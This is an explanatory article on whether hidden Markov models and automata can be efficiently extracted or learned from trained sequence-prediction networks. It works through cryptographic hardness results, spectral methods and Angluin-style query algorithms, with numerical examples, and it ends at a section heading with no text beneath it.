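# Computational hardness and the extraction of probabilistic models from neural network weights

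## What does it mean to extract a probabilistic model, and when is a task hard?

A neural network for predicting sequences takes a string of symbols and returns a probability for each symbol that could come next. Language models do this with pieces of words, and smaller networks do it with musical notes or board-game moves. The predictions depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large network can have billions of weights. Anyone who has a copy of the network can run it, but its weights are not a readable description of how it makes predictions.

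Extraction means computing, from a neural network's weights, an explicit probabilistic model in a stated form whose predictions match the network's. Marzouk's (2020) master's thesis, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, studies networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time. It describes the long-term aim as a compiler that would turn the "program" in the weights into a symbolic program that engineers could debug and check with ordinary software tools. Whether an efficient compiler could do this for every network is a question for computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The answer depends on what the extraction procedure must return and what information it may use.

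### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A common candidate for the extracted model is the hidden Markov model (HMM), which has a finite set of states that are not observed directly. At each step, the current state emits a visible symbol at random, and the model then moves at random to the next state. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (Zubia and Jansen, 2026) specifies an HMM by three tables of probabilities: those of starting in each state, of moving from each state to each possible next state, and of emitting each symbol from each state.

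One example model has two states, A and B, and is equally likely to start in either. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches to the other with probability 0.1. State A emits the symbol 1 with probability 0.8, and state B emits it with probability 0.2; otherwise the symbol is 0.

Suppose the first symbol is 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model was in state A when it emitted that symbol is

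(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The state may then switch, so the probability of A at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability that the next symbol is also 1 is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. The probability that A emitted this next symbol is about 0.92 if the symbol is 1 and about 0.42 if it is 0.

The pair of probabilities that changes with each symbol (0.74 for A and 0.26 for B, after one step) is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given the symbols so far. It contains all the information from past symbols that helps predict future ones. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states inside trained networks. They point out that prediction involves two separate tasks, learning the process that produces the data and working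 out which state that process is in now from a finite run of symbols. Someone who knows all the numbers in the example above still has to calculate a new belief state after every symbol.

A probabilistic automaton is closely related to an HMM. *Probabilistic Finite-State Machines* (Vidal, Thollard and colleagues, 2005) defines it as a machine that picks a starting state at random and then repeatedly either stops or emits a symbol and moves to another state, each with a fixed probability. Some authors, including Zubia and Jansen, use the same name for a machine that reads a string and accepts it with some probability, but only the generating kind matters for sequence prediction. If the automaton never stops, the two formalisms are equivalent, which *Links between probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models* (Dupont, Denis and Esposito, 2005) proves by converting each into the other. An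 HMM with n states becomes an automaton with n states. The reverse conversion can need more states, but at most n². This difference is small enough that results about one formalism usually carry over to the other.

We can't expect exact agreement from a trained network, so extraction needs a measure of closeness. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all strings. For example, the two-state model gives the strings 11 and 00 probability 0.322 each and 10 and 01 probability 0.178 each, while a fair coin gives all four 0.25. Half the sum of the differences is 0.144. The two distributions differ by this amount on the event that the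 two symbols match, which has probability 0.644 under the model and 0.5 under the coin.

### What the procedure might return

The weakest requirement is a program that computes the probability of any string. By that standard there is nothing to extract, because the network already provides this when its next-symbol probabilities are multiplied along the string. The same requirement is demanding for a learner that starts from data alone. There are 2^100 binary strings of length 100, too many to write out in a table, so Kakade and colleagues ask instead for a compact representation from which one can quickly compute the probability of any string.

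A stricter request fixes the model's form and limits its size, for example by asking for an HMM with at most fifty states whose distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the network's. Such a model may not exist for a given network. If it does, it could be far smaller than the weights, and people could analyse it with standard HMM methods.

Interpretability researchers usually also want a model whose hidden variables a person can name ("inside a quotation", "the reviewer is annoyed"). Matching predictions cannot guarantee this, since different HMMs can produce the same distribution over strings. Zubia and Jansen mention trivial ways to build an equivalent HMM, such as renaming the states or adding dummy states. A less trivial case arises if both states in the example emit 1 with probability one half. The output is then a sequence of fair coin flips whatever the switching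 probability is, so an observer could not learn from any amount of it how often the state changes, or even that there are two states.

Compactness and readability can also conflict. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study models of an agent's environment and argue that no single model has every property a designer would want. They save memory by allowing quasi-probabilities, which are used like probabilities but can be negative, at the expense of interpretability. A small model in a fixed form can therefore meet a request for compactness without meeting one for readability.

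### Disagreement over "world models"

Much of the current debate about what networks learn uses "world model" for what one would hope to extract, but the term has no settled meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that the term now covers both systems that plan by predicting the results of actions and video generators that don't explicitly represent actions.

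Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, define the recovery of a world model by the network's behaviour alone. Their "world" is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states and no randomness in its moves. A network recovers that world if it gives positive probability to exactly the sequences the automaton allows. Near misses on this test can be badly misleading. In their cumulative version of Connect-4, two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A predictor that always gives each column probability 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet when the columns are 1,000 disks high, it proposes a valid move in more than 99% of states. Networks that the researchers trained on Manhattan taxi routes also predicted valid turns almost every time, but the street map reconstructed from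 their output had streets with impossible orientations.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, instead say that a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal activity to a simplified description of the world. In one of their examples, a network that predicts the text of Amazon reviews has a single neuron that tracks the writer's sentiment. *When do neural networks learn world models?* studies a different target, the hidden variables that generated the data. It gives a proof that, under mild assumptions, networks with a bias towards simple functions recover those variables when they train on many tasks, though the result is sensitive to the network's architecture.

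A system can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. For example, a program that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table of every possible sequence of moves passes the behavioural test of Vafa and colleagues. Li and colleagues use the same case to argue that perfect accuracy is not enough, because calling the table a "model" of the game seems unhelpful. The definition of Rosas and colleagues is broad enough to count even a bare record of the whole history as a valid, though very wasteful, world model. A claim that extraction is possible or impossible therefore has little content unless the person making it specifies which kind of model they mean.

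### What the procedure may look at

With samples, the weakest form of access, the procedure receives strings that the model generated but cannot choose them. With queries, the procedure chooses a prefix and queries the model about what follows. Kakade and colleagues consider a strong version, which returns the exact probability of a chosen continuation, and a weaker one, which returns a single random continuation. With access to the weights, the procedure has the network itself and can see every intermediate number the network computes.

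Each form of access includes the weaker ones. Someone with the weights can answer queries by running the network on any prefix, and can produce samples by drawing symbols from its predictions, so a fast method based on queries also works for them. A proof that extraction is hard even with the weights would therefore show that it is also hard with only queries or samples. But a proof that samples are not enough would not rule out a fast method that uses the weights.

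### When a task counts as hard

An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For example, a string's probability under an HMM is defined as a sum over every possible path through the hidden states. With two states and 100 symbols, there are about 10^30 paths, but updating the belief state one symbol at a time gives the same probability in 100 short steps. For learning problems, Kakade and colleagues also require the running time to grow only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

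Complexity theorists compare problems by reduction. A reduction from problem P to problem Q translates every instance of P into an instance of Q, so a fast algorithm for Q would give a fast algorithm for P. Zubia and Jansen describe a reduction from logic to polynomial equations. It replaces each true-or-false variable with a number x satisfying x(1 − x) = 0, "not x" with 1 − x, and "x and y" with xy. A solver for polynomial equations can then solve logic problems.

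A problem is NP-hard if every problem whose solutions one can check in polynomial time reduces to it. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA that agrees with a given set of labelled strings is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves any NP-hard problem, although nobody has proved it.

NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but one may still solve nearly all the instances that arise in practice. For example, Gold's theorem says that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a data set is NP-hard, and it would still hold if an efficient method succeeded on 99 data sets in 100. Average-case hardness is a claim about instances drawn at random from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs this kind of hardness because a cipher would be insecure if an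 efficient method recovered even one key in 100.

Cryptographic hardness therefore rests on the assumption that no efficient algorithm solves some well-studied problem on random instances. The example most relevant to HMMs is learning parity with noise, where the task is to find a secret set of bit positions from random strings with unreliable labels. Applying either worst-case or cryptographic hardness theorems to a trained network requires a further argument, because ordinary training does not search for the worst possible weights or draw them from the distribution that a cryptographic theorem assumes.

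Whether a task is hard also depends on the form the answer must take. Proper learning requires a hypothesis in the same form as the target, while improper learning accepts any form. Given data from an HMM, a proper learner must return an HMM, but an improper learner may return a neural network that makes the same predictions. Gold's result depends on requiring the smallest automaton, because if any consistent program were acceptable, one could simply store the data.

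The following results show that these distinctions can change whether a task is hard. Zubia and Jansen report the first three, and Kakade and colleagues report the last two. A weighted automaton multiplies one matrix of real numbers per symbol, and these numbers need not be probabilities.

| Task | What the solver has | What it must return | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit labelled strings | The strings | The smallest DFA | NP-hard |
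| Shrink a probabilistic automaton | The whole automaton | The smallest equivalent probabilistic automaton | NP-hard |
| Shrink a weighted automaton | The whole automaton | The smallest equivalent weighted automaton | Polynomial time |
| Approximate an HMM in total variation distance | Samples | Any compact evaluator | Hard, under a cryptographic assumption |
| Approximate an HMM in total variation distance | Samples and exact conditional probabilities | Any compact evaluator | Polynomial time (for binary symbols) |

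In both shrinking tasks the solver can see the entire machine, but the required outputs differ. Linear algebra quickly finds the smallest weighted automaton, but its matrices may contain negative entries, which cannot be probabilities. The two HMM tasks require the same output and differ only in access. The hardness of learning from samples therefore does not show that the task is hard for someone who has the weights. Similarly, a fast method for shrinking weighted automata does not imply a fast way to find hidden states with genuine probabilities.

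## Why are hidden Markov models and automata hard to learn from samples?

The main obstacle to learning an HMM from samples is computation rather than lack of data. Kakade and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the HMM that gives the observed strings the highest probability, uses samples efficiently, but nobody knows how to do this quickly for every HMM. Evidence that no fast method exists comes from cryptography, and researchers first found it for automata without randomness.

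### Learning as code-breaking

Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, considered a learner that receives strings labelled accept or reject by an unknown DFA and has to predict the labels of new strings. Their argument treats an eavesdropper on a public-key cipher, such as RSA, as a learning algorithm. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but decrypting it requires a secret key. The eavesdropper can therefore encrypt any number of her own messages and keep the pairs of ciphertext and message. Those pairs are labelled examples of decryption, so an efficient algorithm that learned decryption from examples would break the cipher.

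To apply this to automata, Kearns and Valiant had to make decryption simple enough for a small machine. RSA decryption raises the ciphertext to a secret power and takes the remainder after division by a large number. They put the ciphertext's square, fourth power, eighth power and so on into each example, so that anyone with the secret exponent only has to multiply the right entries together. The label is the last bit of the message, which a small Boolean formula can compute. An earlier reduction by Pitt and Warmuth turns any efficient learner for DFAs into one for Boolean formulas, so an efficient learner for DFAs would break RSA and factor large numbers of a kind that cryptographers use. Both results hold even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing.

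These hardness results also hold whatever form the learner's answer takes, unlike Gold's theorem about the smallest automaton. Because they are this general, the evidence rests on cryptographic assumptions and not on P ≠ NP. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, observe that the usual reductions from NP-hard problems do not seem to work when the learner may return any hypothesis, and that nobody had proved such a result from NP-hardness.

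The theorem's examples are lists of powers of ciphertexts, an unnatural source of strings, so the result may not apply to most automata found in practice.

### From labels to distributions

Abe and Warmuth (1992) showed that finding the probabilistic automaton that best fits a given distribution is hard unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof applies only to large alphabets and to learners that return an automaton, so it left open whether a learner could succeed on binary strings or by returning another kind of program.

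*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two things a learner might return. An evaluator takes a string and computes its probability, while a generator turns random bits into strings with the right frequencies. For distributions generated by simple circuits of OR gates, the paper gives an efficient algorithm that reconstructs the circuit exactly, even though computing the probability of a given output is intractable.

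They proved that if learning parity with noise is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn an evaluator for probabilistic automata from samples, even with only two symbols. They proved hardness for generators only for a much richer class, the distributions that arbitrary polynomial-size circuits can produce. Their result therefore leaves open whether an efficient learner could imitate any probabilistic automaton without being able to compute the probabilities of strings. A network that outputs next-symbol probabilities is an evaluator, so the theorem also limits what any efficient training method can achieve from samples alone.

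### Encoding a parity problem as an HMM

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In learning parity with noise (LPN), the learner has to find a secret set of positions in a bit string. It receives random bit strings, each labeled with the parity of the bits in the secret positions, but noise flips a fixed fraction of the labels. Finding the secret set is equivalent to predicting the noiseless labels of new strings.

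A small example has four random bits, the secret set {1, 3} and a noise rate of 0.1. The first and third bits of 1011 are both 1, so their parity is 0 and the label is 0 with probability 0.9. If we write the label as a fifth symbol, 10110 has probability 1/16 × 0.9 = 0.05625 and 10111 has probability 1/16 × 0.1 = 0.00625.

An HMM can generate these five-symbol strings. Its hidden state holds the current bit and the running parity, which is the parity of the secret bits so far. At each of the first four steps, the model emits a fair random bit, and the running parity flips only if that bit is 1 and its position is in the secret set. At the fifth step, the model emits the running parity with probability 0.9 and the opposite bit with probability 0.1. For 1011, the running parity starts at 0, becomes 1 after the first bit, stays at 1 after the second, returns to 0 after the third and stays at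 0 after the fourth.

Suppose that some efficient algorithm could learn any HMM from samples and return an evaluator. It could then solve LPN as follows:

1. Append each label to its bit string and give the results to the algorithm as samples.
2. For a new string such as 0110, use the evaluator to compute the probabilities of 01100 and 01101.
3. Predict the label that has the higher probability.

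Here the first bit is 0 and the third is 1, so the parity is 1. The true probabilities are 0.00625 for 01100 and 0.05625 for 01101. An evaluator close enough to the true distribution will get this comparison right for almost every string. The same steps work for a thousand bits, though they are unnecessary with four because there are only 16 possible secret sets.

The samples reveal little about the parity unless the learner examines the right symbols together. Suppose it tabulates how often each pattern of bits 1, 2 and 4 occurs with each label, ignoring bit 3. Bit 3 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and reverses the parity half the time, so both labels are equally likely whatever the other bits are. All 16 patterns in the table therefore have probability 1/16. The same happens if the learner leaves out bit 1, and if it leaves out the label, only random bits remain. Of the 31 non-empty groups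 of symbols, 27 are indistinguishable from coin flips. The other four all contain bit 1, bit 3 and the label. In the smallest of these, the patterns with an even number of 1s have probability 0.225 each and the others have 0.025 each.

If the secret set contains 500 of 1,000 bits, every group of 500 or fewer symbols looks perfectly random. A learner could measure the exact frequency of every pair, triple or ten-symbol pattern and still learn nothing about the secret set.

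Mossel and Roch (2006) point out in *Learning Nonsingular Phylogenies and Hidden Markov Models* that four hidden states are enough for this construction at any string length, one for each combination of current bit and running parity. Their definition of an HMM allows the transition probabilities to vary by position, so a secret position can have a different table from the others. If the same table must apply at every step, as in Zubia and Jansen's definition, the state must also record the position. Kakade and colleagues use that version, which takes about 4T states for strings of length T, or 20 in the example. The number of states still grows only linearly with string length, so an efficient learner would have to handle HMMs of this size.

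### How hard is learning parity with noise?

Without noise, the problem is easy. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, finds the secret set from slightly more examples than there are bits. This method fails with noise because a few wrong equations make the whole solution wrong. At a noise rate of 0.1, the probability that 1,000 labels are all correct is less than one in 10^45.

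The data still determine the answer. With 1,000 bits and 5,000 examples, the true set will agree with about 90 per cent of the labels, and almost certainly no other set will agree with even 80 per cent. But a learner that checks every set would have to check 2^1000 of them.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster attack in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. It finds pairs of examples that agree on a block of positions and adds them modulo 2, which turns that block into zeros. Repeating this on further blocks leaves examples with only a few non-zero positions, where the effect of the secret is easy to see. Each addition also makes the labels noisier. If each label is correct with probability 0.9, the sum of two is correct with probability 0.82, and the sum of four with probability about 0.70. Longer blocks reduce the number of additions, but examples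 that agree on a long block are rare.

With the best number of rounds, the attack takes time 2^O(n/log n) for n bits at a constant noise rate, where the O hides a constant factor in the exponent. After a rounds, each final example combines about 2^a original ones, so the number of final examples needed to average out the noise is exponential in 2^a. Finding matching blocks of n/a bits takes time exponential in n/a. If a is half the base-2 logarithm of n, 2^a is √n and n/a is 2n/log n, so the n/a term dominates. For 1,000 bits, n/log n is about 100, so the attack takes far less time than 2^1000, but its time still grows faster than any polynomial in n.

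According to *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024), this is still the best known bound on the running time when the noise rate is constant. Researchers still consider a better algorithm unlikely. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) proves that learning distributions over n bits that depend on only k of them is computationally equivalent to LPN with a secret set of k bits. It concludes that significantly improving its algorithm would require a breakthrough on LPN.

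If LPN is hard, almost all of these parity HMMs are hard to learn. Given examples for any secret set, a learner can choose a random set of its own and add that set's parity on each example to the label. The results are examples for a new, uniformly random secret, and finding that secret lets the learner recover the original. An algorithm that succeeded on a reasonable fraction of secrets would therefore succeed on all of them after a few tries. These HMMs are still a tiny and unusual subset of all HMMs, and the argument does not apply to an HMM fitted to speech or DNA.

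### Is it easier to predict only the next symbol?

Closeness in total variation distance is a strict requirement because it applies to the whole string. For the 1,000-bit parity HMM, a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability matches the true distribution exactly on the first 1,000 symbols. On the label, it loses about 0.53 bits compared with the true model, or roughly 0.0005 bits per symbol when averaged over the string. Its total variation distance from the true distribution is still 0.4. A model can therefore have an almost perfect average loss per symbol without having learned anything about the hidden state.

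*Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) gives evidence that good average prediction, like learning the full distribution, is not always feasible. The evidence comes from random constraint problems, in which the learner sees many short logical conditions on a set of variables and has to tell whether they are purely random or whether some assignment of the variables satisfies unusually many of them. The paper builds a model that emits the k parts of a random condition and then m bits whose values usually depend on a hidden assignment. A learner that predicted those bits well could tell the two cases apart, which the paper assumes is hard to do. An HMM can generate this output with 2^m(2k + m) + m hidden states, a number that does not depend on the number of variables.

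In *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, Han, Jiang and Wu (2024) study a learner that sees one sequence of n symbols and predicts the next. They measure error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average information lost by using the predicted probabilities in place of the true ones. Their results depend on the number of hidden states, k, and the number of possible symbols, ℓ.

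| Hidden states | Possible symbols | What a polynomial-time predictor can achieve | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Error of order (log n)/n, the best possible for any method | None |
| k, with log k × log ℓ much smaller than log n | ℓ | Error of order (log k × log ℓ)/log n or less | None |
| k, at least slightly more than log n | 2 or more | No error of smaller order than log k/(log n × log log n) | LPN is hard |
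| A large enough constant | At least a fixed power of n | No error that shrinks to zero | Random constraint problems are hard |

The method in the second row predicts from only about the last log n symbols. The third row uses a version of the parity HMM that, in each cycle, emits r random bits and then s noisy labels, each for a different secret subset of those r bits. The length r is a large constant times log n × log log n. Blum and colleagues' algorithm can find a secret subset in polynomial time if it lies within the first c × log n × log log n bits, for some constant c, so r is chosen to be just too long for their algorithm.

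Only the label positions are hard to predict, and they make up a fraction s/(r + s) of the sequence. The hidden state has to store all s running parities, so s can be no larger than about log k, and the label positions add little to the average error. In the binary case, the lower bound falls to zero as n grows if the number of states grows slowly, and the method in the second row reaches a similar error without finding any of the secrets. It is unknown whether an efficient predictor can achieve vanishing error on binary sequences when the number of states grows as a power of n. For binary data, the lower bounds are therefore much weaker for average prediction than for learning the distribution.

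### When samples are enough

Many HMMs are easy to learn, and Mossel and Roch looked for the property that separates them from the parity HMM. The difference lies in the parity HMM's table of transition probabilities at a position in the secret set. Each state encodes the current bit and the parity of the secret bits before it.

| From | To 0, even | To 1, even | To 0, odd | To 1, odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
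| 0, even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, odd | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, odd | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, even | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rows come in identical pairs, so only two are independent and the table has rank 2. Its determinant is 0, so it has no inverse, and one cannot recover the distribution over current states from the distribution over next states. The transition loses some of the information about the current state and keeps the rest. Mossel and Roch identify this combination, a determinant at or near 0 with a rank above 1, as the apparent source of the hardness.

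The hard case cannot occur with two states, because a two-by-two transition table with determinant 0 has two identical rows, so the next state does not depend on the current one. The two-state HMM from the previous section is far from this case. Its transition table has determinant 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.8, and its emission table has determinant 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.6.

Mossel and Roch's Theorem 2 gives conditions under which an algorithm can learn an HMM to any required total variation distance in polynomial time. The theorem covers strings of length n in which the hidden and visible variables take the same number of values. It assumes that every table has a determinant of absolute value greater than 1/n^c for some constant c, and that no hidden state is too rare. The algorithm returns an HMM.

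If LPN is hard, this condition is close to the best possible. Suppose we change every transition of the parity HMM so that the state stays where it is with a tiny probability 1/n^τ. This generally makes the tables invertible, but each string has only about n transitions, so a sample of far fewer than n^(τ−1) strings will almost certainly look the same as one from the original model. For any given polynomial-time learner, we can choose τ large enough that its sample almost certainly won't reveal the change. The theorem can therefore allow determinants that shrink like a fixed power of n, but no single polynomial-time algorithm can handle every power.

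Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, gave a method that needs only the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples. It uses one matrix for each symbol, whose entries give the probability of emitting that symbol from one state and then moving to another. For the symbol 1 in the two-state example, the matrix is

A₁ = [0.72 0.02; 0.08 0.18],

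where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying it by the starting probabilities (0.5, 0.5) gives (0.37, 0.13). The sum, 0.5, is the probability that the first symbol is 1. Multiplying by A₁ again gives (0.269, 0.053), and the sum is 0.322, the probability of the string 11. In general, one multiplies the matrices for the symbols in order and adds up the entries of the result.

The learner can't observe the hidden states, so it can't estimate A₁ directly. It can estimate the table P of probabilities for the first two symbols, and the table P₁ of probabilities for the first and third symbols when the second is 1. If O is the emission table, with a column for each hidden state, a short calculation gives

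P₁P⁻¹ = O A₁ O⁻¹.

The left side contains only observable frequencies. The right side is A₁ in different coordinates, and changing coordinates does not alter the probability of any string. In the two-state example, P has entries 0.322 for matching symbols and 0.178 for different ones. Its determinant is 0.072, so it has an inverse. If there are more symbols than states, P has no ordinary inverse, so the algorithm first reduces it to one dimension per hidden state using a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation.

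For the parity HMM, every entry of P is 0.25, so the table has rank 1 and the inverse does not exist. Pairs and triples occur with the same frequencies as in coin flips, so the method cannot distinguish the two.

*Implementing spectral methods for hidden Markov models with real-valued emissions* (2014) states the condition for success: every hidden state must have a positive starting probability, and the transition and emission tables must both have rank equal to the number of hidden states. The rank condition requires at least as many symbols as states. Even when it holds, the guarantee weakens as the smallest non-zero singular value of P shrinks and errors in the estimated frequencies have a larger effect.

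The algorithm returns an observable operator model, whose internal coordinates need not be probabilities of hidden states. *A Sober Look at Spectral Learning* (2014) notes that Hsu and colleagues also show how to recover the usual HMM tables from the model's matrices. So when the full-rank condition holds, samples can yield the hidden structure as well as the predictions.

### What causes the hardness

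A hard case of this kind must lack full rank, but not every model that lacks full rank is hard to learn. The variant of the two-state example that outputs fair coin flips has an emission table with determinant 0, yet it is trivial to predict. The noiseless parity HMM has the same singular transition tables as the noisy one, and its small groups of symbols look just as random, but Gaussian elimination finds the secret quickly.

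The full-rank condition also fails for many ordinary models, including any HMM with fewer symbols than hidden states, as Kakade and colleagues point out. Some of these models are still learnable. In work they describe, Sharan and colleagues (2017) replace single symbols with short blocks, whose length is about the logarithm of the number of states. The spectral approach then works again if the blocks before and after a position distinguish the hidden states well enough.

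Short blocks don't help with the noisy parity HMM because the running parity depends on bits at secret positions spread over the whole string, and the other bits give no information about the parity if even one of these is missing. Averages over small groups of symbols are therefore uninformative, and the noise prevents an exact algebraic solution. The HMM is hard to learn because its hidden state carries information about a later symbol, but a learner who cannot choose which prefixes to query can detect this only by finding the right large group of symbols among exponentially many.

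## Does having the trained network remove that hardness?

The hardness results for HMMs apply to learners that cannot choose which strings they receive. Someone with a trained network's weights can run the network on any prefix and read off the probability of each next symbol. With this access, the parity HMM becomes easy to learn.

### Finding a secret parity with queries

Suppose a network predicts a parity HMM with 100 random bits and a noise rate of 0.1. To test whether position 7 is in the secret set, we give the network the string with a 1 in position 7 and 0s everywhere else. The parity of the secret bits is 1 if position 7 is in the set and 0 if it isn't, so the network gives the label 1 a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Each forward pass tests one position, so 100 passes recover the whole set. In the four-bit example with secret set {1, 3}, the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and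 0.1.

Kakade and colleagues describe the same attack for a learner who chooses the prefix but sees only a random label. Each label is wrong a tenth of the time, so the learner repeats the query and takes a majority vote. With 25 labels per position, the vote is wrong less than once in a million, and 2,500 labels are enough for all 100 positions. A learner with samples alone can't repeat a query, because it will almost certainly never see the same 100 bits twice.

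The attack depends on the network's output for 100 particular strings out of about 10^30. Random training data would almost certainly contain none of them, and a network could be wrong on all of them with no measurable effect on its average accuracy.

Random strings avoid this problem. We pick 100 bits at random, note which label the network makes more likely, flip bit 7 and run the network again. If position 7 is in the secret set, the more likely label should change, and otherwise it should stay the same. Each of the two strings is uniformly random on its own, so if the network favours the wrong label on at most 5 per cent of strings, it favours the right label for both strings in at least 90 per cent of pairs. A majority vote over 25 random pairs is again wrong less than once in a million, and finding the whole set takes 5,000 forward passes.

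This works because flipping a given bit has the same effect on the parity in every string. An arbitrary HMM has no such rule, so a general method needs another way to decide which prefixes to query.

### Angluin's algorithm for automata

In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), Angluin solved this problem for DFAs with an algorithm called L*. Kearns and Valiant's cryptographic result implies that DFAs are hard to learn from labelled samples, but L* learns them exactly in polynomial time by using two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner chooses a string and finds out whether the automaton accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton and is either told that it is correct or given a counterexample, a string that the proposed and true automata classify differently.

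L* finds states by their effects. Two prefixes must lead to different states if the automaton accepts some continuation after one of them and rejects it after the other. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, describe a version that keeps a list of access words, each of which stands for one state, and a list of test words, which tell those states apart. It works as follows:

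1. Extend each access word by each possible symbol, and use membership queries to find an access word that gives the same results on every test.
2. If an extended word matches none of them, add it to the access words and repeat step 1.
3. Once every extended word has a match, read the matches as the moves of an automaton and submit it as an equivalence query.
4. If a counterexample comes back, use it to find a new access word and a new test word, and return to step 1.

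The notes use an automaton that reads the letters a and b and accepts a string if the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The learner starts with the empty word as its only access word and only test. The automaton accepts neither a nor b, so both match the empty word, and the learner first proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. The string bbb is a counterexample. It adds the access word b and the test bb, because the true automaton accepts bb after b but not after the empty word. The second proposal has two states but still rejects everything, so bbb is a counterexample again and adds the access word bb and the test b. The word bbb now matches none of the access words, so it becomes the fourth. The results are as follows.

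| Access word | No continuation | Then b | Then bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| b | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| bb | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| bbb | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The four rows are all different, and the resulting four-state automaton is correct.

In step 4, the learner finds where the proposed automaton goes wrong. It replaces the first i symbols of the counterexample with the access word for the state the proposed automaton reaches after reading them, then makes a membership query on the result. The answer matches the counterexample's true label when i = 0 and the automaton's incorrect label when the whole string is replaced, so a binary search over i finds a position where the answer changes.

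Each counterexample adds at least one access word, and there are never more access words than states in the smallest correct automaton. For m states, k symbols and counterexamples of length at most n, L* therefore needs at most m equivalence queries and about m²(1 + k) + m log n membership queries. With 1,000 states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, that is about three million membership queries.

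If the network classifies strings, a forward pass can answer a membership query, but it cannot answer an equivalence query about whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string. The usual substitute is to compare the two on random strings. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares equivalence queries with learning that only has to be probably and approximately correct on random examples. If the automaton disagrees with the network on more than 1 per cent of strings, the probability that 1,000 random strings reveal no disagreement is at most about 0.00004. An automaton that passes this test is probably close to the network on the distribution the test strings came from, with no guarantee about other strings.

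### Extending the algorithm to hidden Markov models

L* relies on exact matches between prefixes, but an HMM may not have any. Even the two-state example can reach a different belief state after almost every history, so no finite list of histories would contain a match for each one. Kakade and colleagues replace matching with linear algebra.

For a given length of history, consider a matrix with one column for each history and one row for each possible future. Each entry is the probability of that future after that history. In an HMM, the history affects the future only through the belief state, so

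Pr(future | history) = sum over states s of Pr(future | s) × Pr(s | history).

Every column is therefore a mixture of the same few columns, one for each hidden state. The rank of the matrix is at most the number of hidden states, even though the matrix has exponentially many rows and columns. The rank of the distribution is the largest such rank over all lengths. A small set of histories, called a basis, then has columns whose linear combinations give every other column.

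In the two-state example, the histories 1 and 0 form a basis. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.644 after the history 1, 0.356 after 0 and about 0.701 after 11. If c is the coefficient of history 1 in the combination for 11, the coefficient of history 0 is 1 − c, because the probabilities of all futures add up to 1 after each history. So 0.644c + 0.356(1 − c) = 0.701, and c is about 1.2. The probability of any future after 11, of any length, is therefore about 1.2 times its probability after 1, minus 0.2 times its probability after 0. We found these coefficients from three queries without using the hidden states.

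The learner does not have to store coefficients for every history, because one matrix per symbol can update them. For the symbol 1, the column for a basis history b is the probability of 1 after b, multiplied by the coefficients for the history b1. In the example this gives

B₁ = [0.772 0.228; −0.128 0.128].

The coefficients for the empty history are (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying them by B₁ gives (0.5, 0), whose entries sum to 0.5, the probability of the string 1. Multiplying by B₁ again gives (0.386, −0.064), whose entries sum to 0.322, the probability of 11. The HMM's own matrix A₁ gave the same probabilities earlier. However, −0.064 cannot be the probability of a hidden state, so the learner has an observable operator model, and turning it into an HMM is a separate problem.

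One basis is enough here because the HMM's tables are the same at every step. In general, Kakade and colleagues use a separate basis for each history length and a separate matrix for each symbol and position. For strings of length T with k possible symbols and rank r, this takes kT matrices, each with at most r² entries.

### Choosing the basis

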